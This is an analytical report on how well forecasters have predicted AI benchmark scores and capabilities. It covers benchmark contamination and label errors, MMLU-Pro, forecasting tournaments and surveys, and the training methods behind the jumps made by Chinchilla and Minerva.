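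Reworded copies of test questions make it hard to distinguish preparation from contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that many such copies remained in the training data of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo-2, even though its developers had tried hard to remove them. In controlled experiments, training on reworded copies raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points but produced no gain on a comparison benchmark. Testing models on a second benchmark from the same field would therefore help expose inflated scores.

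### The highest meaningful score

Errors in the exam, by contrast, make good models look worse. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 people check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, or 5,700 in all. The checkers judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, then whether that option matched the answer key. Where possible, they also looked up the original source. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions are faulty.

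The highest meaningful score is above the 93.5% that people sometimes infer from this, because a model can still be marked right on a faulty question. The next table estimates how many points a perfect test-taker would lose, assuming she guesses when no option is correct, picks the expected answer half the time when several are correct, and scores anywhere from chance to perfect on unclear questions.

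| Fault | Share of questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 1.42 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 0.47 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 0.77 |
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 0 to 1.85 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 0 to 0.33 |
| Total | 6.49% | 2.7 to 4.8 |

On these assumptions, the ceiling is between 95% and 97%. A model that scored much higher would probably have memorized wrong answers from the answer key. GPT-5 scored 92.5%, so faulty questions could account for between a third and two thirds of its errors.

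Faulty questions are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions checked were faulty, and a third had the wrong answer in the key. GPT-4 Turbo scored 60% on all the virology questions and 93% on those without faults.

Gema and colleagues also noticed that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and suggest memorization as a possible reason. A simpler explanation is that most of the faulty questions in those two subjects (11 of 18 and 9 of 13) have several correct options, so a model could easily match the answer key without having seen it.

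### Saturation and MMLU-Pro

MMLU stopped being useful for comparing the best models soon after GPT-4's release. Wang and colleagues point out that most leading models of early to mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%. They blame the faulty questions, the small number of options, and the exam's emphasis on knowledge over reasoning. They also tested eight small models and discarded 5,886 questions, about 42% of the exam, as too easy because more than four of the models answered them correctly.

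Their replacement, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 questions in 14 fields. It combines the harder MMLU questions with new ones, many from college-level science. Most questions have ten options, which lowers the random-guessing score to about 10%. Experts reviewed the questions, but Gema and colleagues say some of MMLU's errors remain. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that MMLU-Pro's creators did not check systematically for overlap with training data.

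When MMLU-Pro launched in June 2024, models scored 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU, and the differences between models were larger. GPT-4o beat GPT-4-Turbo by one point on MMLU but by nine on MMLU-Pro, where it had the top score of 72.6%. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score by 19% but tended to lower scores on MMLU. The flattening of MMLU scores after 2023 was therefore largely due to the exam rather than a slowdown in AI progress.

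Later models have scored well above 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU scores have little room left to rise, and Kaliaperumal found that some score-tracking sites now label the benchmark saturated and leave it out of their rankings. Developers judged their main releases of mid-2026 mostly on long tasks done with tools.

### Can forecasters switch from one exam to the other?

A forecaster who wants to continue the MMLU record with MMLU-Pro needs to know how scores on the two exams correspond. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of public evidence up to August 12, 2026, compares six models' scores on both exams and fits a straight line to them on four different scales. If the slope is 1, any two models are equally far apart on both exams, so a forecaster could convert scores by adding a constant.

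| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (similar, but based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the first two scales, MMLU-Pro looks like a harder version of the same exam. In percentage points, a one-point lead on MMLU goes with a 1.3-point lead on MMLU-Pro. On every scale Costa used, models that did better on one exam tended to do better on the other, as we would expect if the MMLU gains were real.

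Six models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so a log-odds gap between two models could be about 20% smaller or 16% larger on MMLU-Pro. Costa calculates that his comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure was at least about 0.25. The chance of detecting one as small as he observed was about 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. He would need about 23 models to detect a departure of 0.1. Costa calls the comparison a stress test because the two exams differ in content as well as difficulty.

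### Exam scores and practical work

A high MMLU score shows that a model can answer short questions that require recalling and applying a lot of textbook material. It is much weaker evidence that the model can do longer work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, Kaliaperumal records a rise from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. MMLU scores were already so close to the maximum that they could barely reflect that progress.

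Exam knowledge and practical skill also don't always improve together. OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna beat the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.5, on seven of ten benchmarks of professional work and tool use, even though it was worse at academic questions. It was also much worse at recalling details from long texts, scoring 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%.

More realistic benchmarks have the same weakness as MMLU if developers train for them. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, almost four times the previous record. But on Witness, a separate puzzle benchmark, it was statistically tied with two competitors. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) is evidence that skill at one kind of scientific task may not carry over to another either.

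The most direct evidence of usefulness comes from field experiments, which measure how AI affects people's actual work, but these are still rare. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 62 are benchmark scores and four come from field experiments.

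## Do other forecasting records show the same error?

Other forecasters have also underpredicted AI benchmark scores more often than they have overpredicted them. But some groups came close in 2025, and forecasts of other AI measures, such as computing power and revenue, have missed in both directions. The records also differ in who made the forecasts, how far ahead they looked and who graded them, so they don't support a simple rule that people underestimate AI.

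### Metaculus questions from 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, which later funded the Hypermind contest, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias. The results fell across the forecasters' distributions about as evenly as they would for an unbiased forecaster.

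That balance came from opposite errors on different kinds of question. Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain this. The tournament is therefore evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate benchmark scores specifically, rather than AI in general.

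These results are consistent with the view that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its practical effects lag behind. Prieto is wary of this view because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. For example, several concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a half-year period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

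The forecasts were also poor in general. Prieto scored them with a version of the logarithmic score in which zero means a forecast did no better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about three forecasts in ten scored below zero. Bad timing doesn't seem to explain the biggest misses, because Prieto found none that seemed to come from a last-minute record like Minerva's on MATH.

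The earlier *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found weak signs that forecasters expected AI progress too soon. It covered 41 questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. Metaculus users expected about 17 of them to happen, and 11 did. If their probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But AI developments tend to arrive together, so the true chance is higher. The more cautious forecasters, at the 25th percentile of the crowd, expected about 14, and their probabilities implied a 25% chance of 11 or fewer.

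These questions had short deadlines, with a median of 77 days. Some developments did not happen because nobody seemed to have tried, and in one case a system met the technical conditions but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. Forecasters who expected these developments overestimated how soon someone would do the work and publish it, which is different from overestimating what AI can do. This kind of error matters less for MMLU and MATH because developers regularly reported scores on them.

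Dillon also examined 16 numerical questions, where progress was faster than expected on eight and slower on eight. Only two results fell in the middle half of the forecasters' distribution, compared with the eight we would expect from well-calibrated forecasts. If the questions were independent, such forecasts would produce two or fewer about 0.2% of the time. So Metaculus users were clearly overconfident, but they didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate progress. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, Metaculus's own review of 152 resolved AI questions, found that their forecasts still comfortably beat naive baselines.

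### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Their median answers implied that AI would be able to do about 9 by February 2023. It could actually do about 10, though the count ranges from 7 to 15 depending on how strictly one reads the task descriptions. The forecasts would have been less accurate if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to be achieved 1.5 times as fast.

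Here too, errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI advanced faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and more slowly in robotics and games. They gave AI an even chance of writing good Python code by 2026, and it could do so by 2023. They thought that a machine would probably fold laundry as well as a person by early 2022, and that AI would beat people at the mobile game Angry Birds by 2020. Neither had happened by 2023, although for Angry Birds this is probably because no laboratory made a serious attempt.

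The researchers' longer-range forecasts for mathematics now look much too slow. They gave AI an even chance of producing and proving top theorems by 2066. Ajeya Cotra recounts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that by August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and that proof-checking software had verified them. These results came 40 years before the researchers' date, though they don't quite complete the survey task, which also required AI to come up with the theorems itself.

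AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and those forecasts look less accurate. Respondents estimated that AI was about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do a few months later, and at least one that AI had already done.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The clearest evidence of underprediction outside the Hypermind contest comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The rest were mostly experts in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other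 people's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about what AI systems would achieve. One concerned QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts, and another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes:

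| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group gave any of the four outcomes an even chance. The outcomes were not independent, since one strong model can do well on all of them. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. Even if olympiad gold had guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would have been only the chance of olympiad gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

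Tournament participants had enough warning to correct their forecasts, which they could revise until October 31, 2022, months after Chinchilla and Minerva had set their records. Metaculus users had access to the same public information, and in July 2022, while the tournament was running, they made much better forecasts of MMLU and MATH scores.

### Superforecasters compared with domain experts

The domain experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on AI. The average logarithmic score, calculated from the figures in the table, is −1.55 for the experts and −2.60 for the superforecasters. This gap is equivalent to the experts giving each outcome that occurred 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

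Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts lost their advantage on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress:

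| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This suggests the experts' advantage on AI came at least partly from general optimism about technology rather than from knowing more about language models. Four AI outcomes and two climate measures are too few to be sure.

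Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This result covers all the resolved questions, so it is limited evidence about AI benchmarks. Predicting no change would have worked terribly for MMLU or MATH. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

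*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes from Steinhardt's contest that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters continued to forecast too low. The contest is weak evidence about either group because it mainly compared Steinhardt's own forecasts with those of Hypermind's paid crowd. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because both groups answered the same questions over the same months.

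### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. Because the panel answers new questions regularly, its results should eventually show whether forecasters learn from their mistakes. So far, only a few of its benchmark forecasts are old enough to check.

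In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert underestimated progress on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert, surveyed between November 20 and December 20, 2025, expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. The question counts the best score on any of the benchmark's changing problem sets, so the forecast for 2026 was too low by at least 19 percentage points.

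The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while a score of 14% would be about two. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by at least one model only from three to five.

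Luck matters a lot with only 15 problems. A model that could solve 14% of problems of this kind would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher, and only the best result counts in this question. GPT-5.2 was probably better than the experts expected, but 15 problems are too few to tell how much better.

Panelists disagreed widely on this question. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast.

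The panel's forecast of time horizons, made between April 20 and May 11, 2026, also looks too low. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures it mainly on software tasks. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

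On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast, and it covered more than four fifths of the rise the experts expected by the end of December.

METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures are for a 50% success rate, so they don't directly answer the panel's question, which was about 80%. But METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in early October and will be about 14 hours at the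 end of the year, four times the experts' forecast. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

Superforecasters no longer seem to be the more cautious group on questions like this one. In the spring 2026 survey, their forecasts for time horizons were slightly more aggressive than the experts'. Since the summer of 2025, they had also raised their expectations of AI's overall impact on society by about twice as much as the experts had. A few months before the spring survey, the institute had found that experts usually predicted more progress when the two groups disagreed.

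### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most accurate set of benchmark forecasts came from volunteers. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the coming year. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development. Their table of benchmark results includes two starting scores in some rows because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was under way:

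| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60, or 0.61 with o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |

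The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tested on five of the seven tasks. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

The Cybench forecast missed by the most, with scores rising by 47 points instead of the expected 27. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but the result was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the miss 12.6 points.

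On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted too high a score. They expected scores to approach the benchmark's ceiling, which seemed reasonable because companies were competing on it and scores had been rising steeply. In log-odds, this overprediction (0.55) was about as large as the underprediction on OSWorld (0.57). The error on Cybench (1.03) was nearly twice as large as either. The errors lean towards underprediction, but five benchmarks are too few to establish a bias.

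Respondents did worse on AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the 3.4-fold growth they expected to the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure explains around 40% of the miss, and faster-than-expected growth explains the rest.

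The forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. They also gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models on autonomy, 60% on cybersecurity and 30% on chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three.

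In 2025 the benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, and revenue was nearly twice its forecast. The revenue result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI beats expectations on tests but falls short in practice. Revenue is only one measure of usefulness, but it reflects AI's actual use more closely than the supercomputer rankings and paper counts in the 2019 tournament.

### The AI 2027 scenario

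Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, concludes that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

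In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends on the group's choice to average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the group considers less important. The result for time horizons is even less clear, because progress was at 66% of the pace on the group's original graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in the forecasting model behind the graph.

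It is also debatable whether falling behind the scenario counts as a failed forecast. The scenario has AI fully automating coding in 2027, but when the group did its grading, one member's median date for this was 2029 and another's was the early 2030s. They had also moved their dates later during 2025, so progress that year was somewhat slower than they had expected.

By late 2026 commentators disagreed about whether events were ahead of the scenario or behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. He considers this several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real work tasks that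 AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. Both could be right, since Mowshowitz relies on the speed of progress at one company and Naam on the length of everyday tasks at another.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between about 15 and 40 hours. The model that held the record at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, and in early March it corrected that estimate to about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

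Her original forecast now looks much better than the revised one. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, close to her January median. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the figure will be about 35 hours at the end of December, still inside her original range. The comparison is imperfect because METR had moved to harder tasks by November, and Cotra had warned that it might struggle to measure such long time horizons. Still, she may have overcorrected, as the Metaculus crowd did when it raised its MATH forecast before June 2023 and moved further from the result.

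Cotra had also predicted whether AI would be able to do ten specific tasks by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. In August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. AI had clearly done two:

- It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would.
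- It had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores.

It had probably also met her standard for making a simple visual novel game. It had found publishable results but explained them poorly, so it was ambiguous whether it could write a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Nobody had shown it organizing a wedding, and it was unclear whether it could handle a child's birthday party.

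Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though the number of tasks completed doesn't show this by itself. She had given five tasks an 80% chance of being done by the end of December and another five a 20% chance. That makes an expected total of five by then, or about three by mid-August if they arrived at a steady rate. AI had done between two and four. Her conclusion depends more on how easily AI passed some of the milestones, especially in mathematics, where she judged progress to be well ahead of her forecast. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

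### What volunteers' forecasts can and cannot show

AI Digest found its respondents mainly through posts on X and its own newsletter, so they don't represent AI researchers, let alone the officials who write regulations. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

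Their success shows that someone could make good one-year forecasts of benchmark scores from public information, but not that forecasters in general have improved since 2022. The 2022 tournament had different participants and benchmarks, and most of its AI questions had longer time horizons. Any of these differences could explain why its forecasts were worse.

Because this group already expected fast progress, its underestimates are better evidence of how other people would have erred than its overestimates are. The group underestimated Cybench scores and AI companies' revenue, and less enthusiastic people would probably have underestimated them by more. It overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, but a more typical forecaster might have guessed too low.

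Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy in its 2022 tournament and participants' views on long-term risks. A good record on benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's predictions about the distant future.

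Cotra and the AI Futures Project deserve credit for making specific predictions that others can check, but they chose their own questions and judged their own results. People may also be more likely to publish a review when they have been surprised. An annual survey with fixed questions would avoid some of these problems, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second edition of the AI Digest survey. To measure what most experts or policymakers expect, such a survey would also need to recruit people who don't already follow AI closely.

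### The records side by side

| Forecasters | When they forecast | Subject | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | 32 tasks, checked in 2023 | Close overall (about 9 expected, 10 done); too slow on language and code, too fast on robotics and games |
| Metaculus users, Open Philanthropy's questions | From 2019 | Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Metaculus users, Open Philanthropy's questions | From 2019 | Computing power and number of papers | Too high |
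| Metaculus users, 2021 analysis | Up to 2021 | 41 possible AI developments | Somewhat too fast (about 17 expected, 11 happened) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | June to October 2022 | Three benchmarks and the olympiad | Too low (average probability of the outcomes 9.7%) |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | June to October 2022 | Three benchmarks and the olympiad | Too low, by less (24.6%) |
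| Both groups, 2022 tournament | June to October 2022 | Climate technology | Too optimistic, experts more so |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Five benchmarks | Two close, two too low, one too high |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies | Too low by about half |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI 2027 scenario, predictions for 2025 | Too fast (actual pace about 65% of the scenario's) |
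| LEAP experts | November to December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Too low (14%, at least 33%), on 15 problems |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Slightly too low so far (24 hours, 27 by November) |
| Cotra | March 2026 | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Probably too high (over 100 hours) |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | April to May 2026 | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Probably too low (3.4 and 3.5 hours, 3.1 already by May) |

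## Which sources of improvement did forecasters leave out?

The jumps in MMLU and MATH scores in 2022 came mostly from better methods and partly from bigger models. DeepMind gained more than seven points on MMLU by using the same amount of computing power differently. Google raised a model's MATH score from 8.8% to 50.3% with extra training on technical text and repeated attempts at each problem. Forecasters in 2021 could have allowed more for methods they had not thought of, even though they could not have known most of these methods in detail. The causes of the 2023 jump are harder to establish because OpenAI published little about GPT-4.

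### A smaller model with more data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives the standard approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

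| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |

Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher with about the same compute. The approximation puts Chinchilla's compute 17% higher, but that difference is not meaningful, since a more detailed count by Hoffmann and colleagues puts Gopher at 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

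Gopher was too big for its data because developers were following advice that Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They estimated that the best size for a model trained with Gopher's compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters.

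The earlier advice came from flawed experiments. Developers normally adjust a model's parameters in smaller and smaller steps during training, and a model does best if the steps are small by the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of step sizes for every model and took some of their measurements partway through, when the steps were still large, so short runs looked worse than they should have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also attributes the bias towards large models to measurements from early in training. Many of the models in the 2020 study were also very small.

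Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. According to the formula, Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data added 0.25. The figures for Chinchilla are 0.08 and 0.16, a lower total. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have had a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, so developers who kept adding parameters without adding data could reduce loss only a little further.

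Some of Chinchilla's advantage had other causes. DeepMind also changed the procedure for adjusting the parameters, stored them more precisely during training, and altered the mix of texts. The first two changes improved much smaller models in separate tests. Nobody trained a large model with only the balance of size and data changed, so we can't say exactly how many of the 7.6 points came from that change.

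The earlier rise from GPT-3 to Gopher was larger, at 16.1 points, with about 1.6 times the compute. Better data probably explains part of it. Rae and colleagues filtered their text for quality, removed duplicates and drew 27% of it from books, compared with 16% for GPT-3. But good data was not enough without a large model. On a high school reading exam with four options per question, Gopher scored 71.6%, while a 7.1-billion-parameter version trained on the same data scored 30.6%.

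Forecasters made their predictions six months before DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, and the leading laboratories had missed it too, so it would be unfair to blame forecasters for not foreseeing it. They could still have expected somebody to find a more efficient way to train, without knowing what it would be. Training practice also kept changing after Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the new rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers now often use far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

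### How Google built Minerva

Minerva started as PaLM, a general language model that Google had already trained. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe what Google did next:

1. It trained PaLM further on technical text, almost all of it from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The largest version trained on 26 billion tokens. Earlier web collections had often lost the formulas during cleaning, so Google took care to keep them.
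2. It placed four problems with worked solutions before each test question, which led the model to write out its reasoning before answering.
3. It had the model answer each question many times (64 for the largest version) and counted only the most common final answer.

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested three sizes of model on MATH:

| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
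| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| With technical training | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| With technical training and majority vote | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, technical training added 24.8 points and the vote another 16.7. PaLM alone would have fallen short of the 12.7% that Hypermind's forecasters expected for June 2022. Their forecast was therefore a reasonable guess at what a bigger general model could do, but it left out how much Google could improve such a model afterwards.

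Size mattered less than the other steps. The smallest model with technical training beat the largest model without it. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added only 6 or 7 points to Minerva's score. This understates the benefit of size, because the 540-billion-parameter version received less than a quarter as much technical training as the 62-billion-parameter one.

A majority vote helps because wrong answers tend to be spread over many possibilities, so the right answer can get the most votes even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%. One attempt will usually be wrong, but a vote over 64 attempts will almost always be right. More attempts won't help if the model's most common answer is wrong, so the gains soon run out. On MATH, 64 attempts gave 97% of the accuracy that a much larger number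 would have given.

It is unclear how much written-out reasoning contributed to scores on MATH, because Google's tests used it throughout. On MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, technical training raised the largest model's score from 58.7% to 63.9%. Written-out reasoning and a vote over 16 answers then raised it to 75.0%, but Lewkowycz and colleagues introduced the two together, so their separate contributions to the 11.1-point gain are unknown.

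Memorization does not seem to explain Minerva's MATH score. Google searched the training pages for 100 problems that the model had solved with confidence and found none of them. Changing the wording or numbers of 20 other solved problems did not consistently lower accuracy. A check of the middle-sized model suggested that about 8% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning, too few to change the conclusion.

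### Could anyone have foreseen Minerva?

Some of the methods behind the improvement were already public when the contest closed in September 2021. Lewkowycz and colleagues cite work from that year showing that training on specialized text made models much better at programming, and forecasters could have guessed that the same would work for mathematics. The main papers Lewkowycz and colleagues cite on majority voting and on prompting models to reason step by step are from 2022, so forecasters would have had to come up with those ideas themselves.

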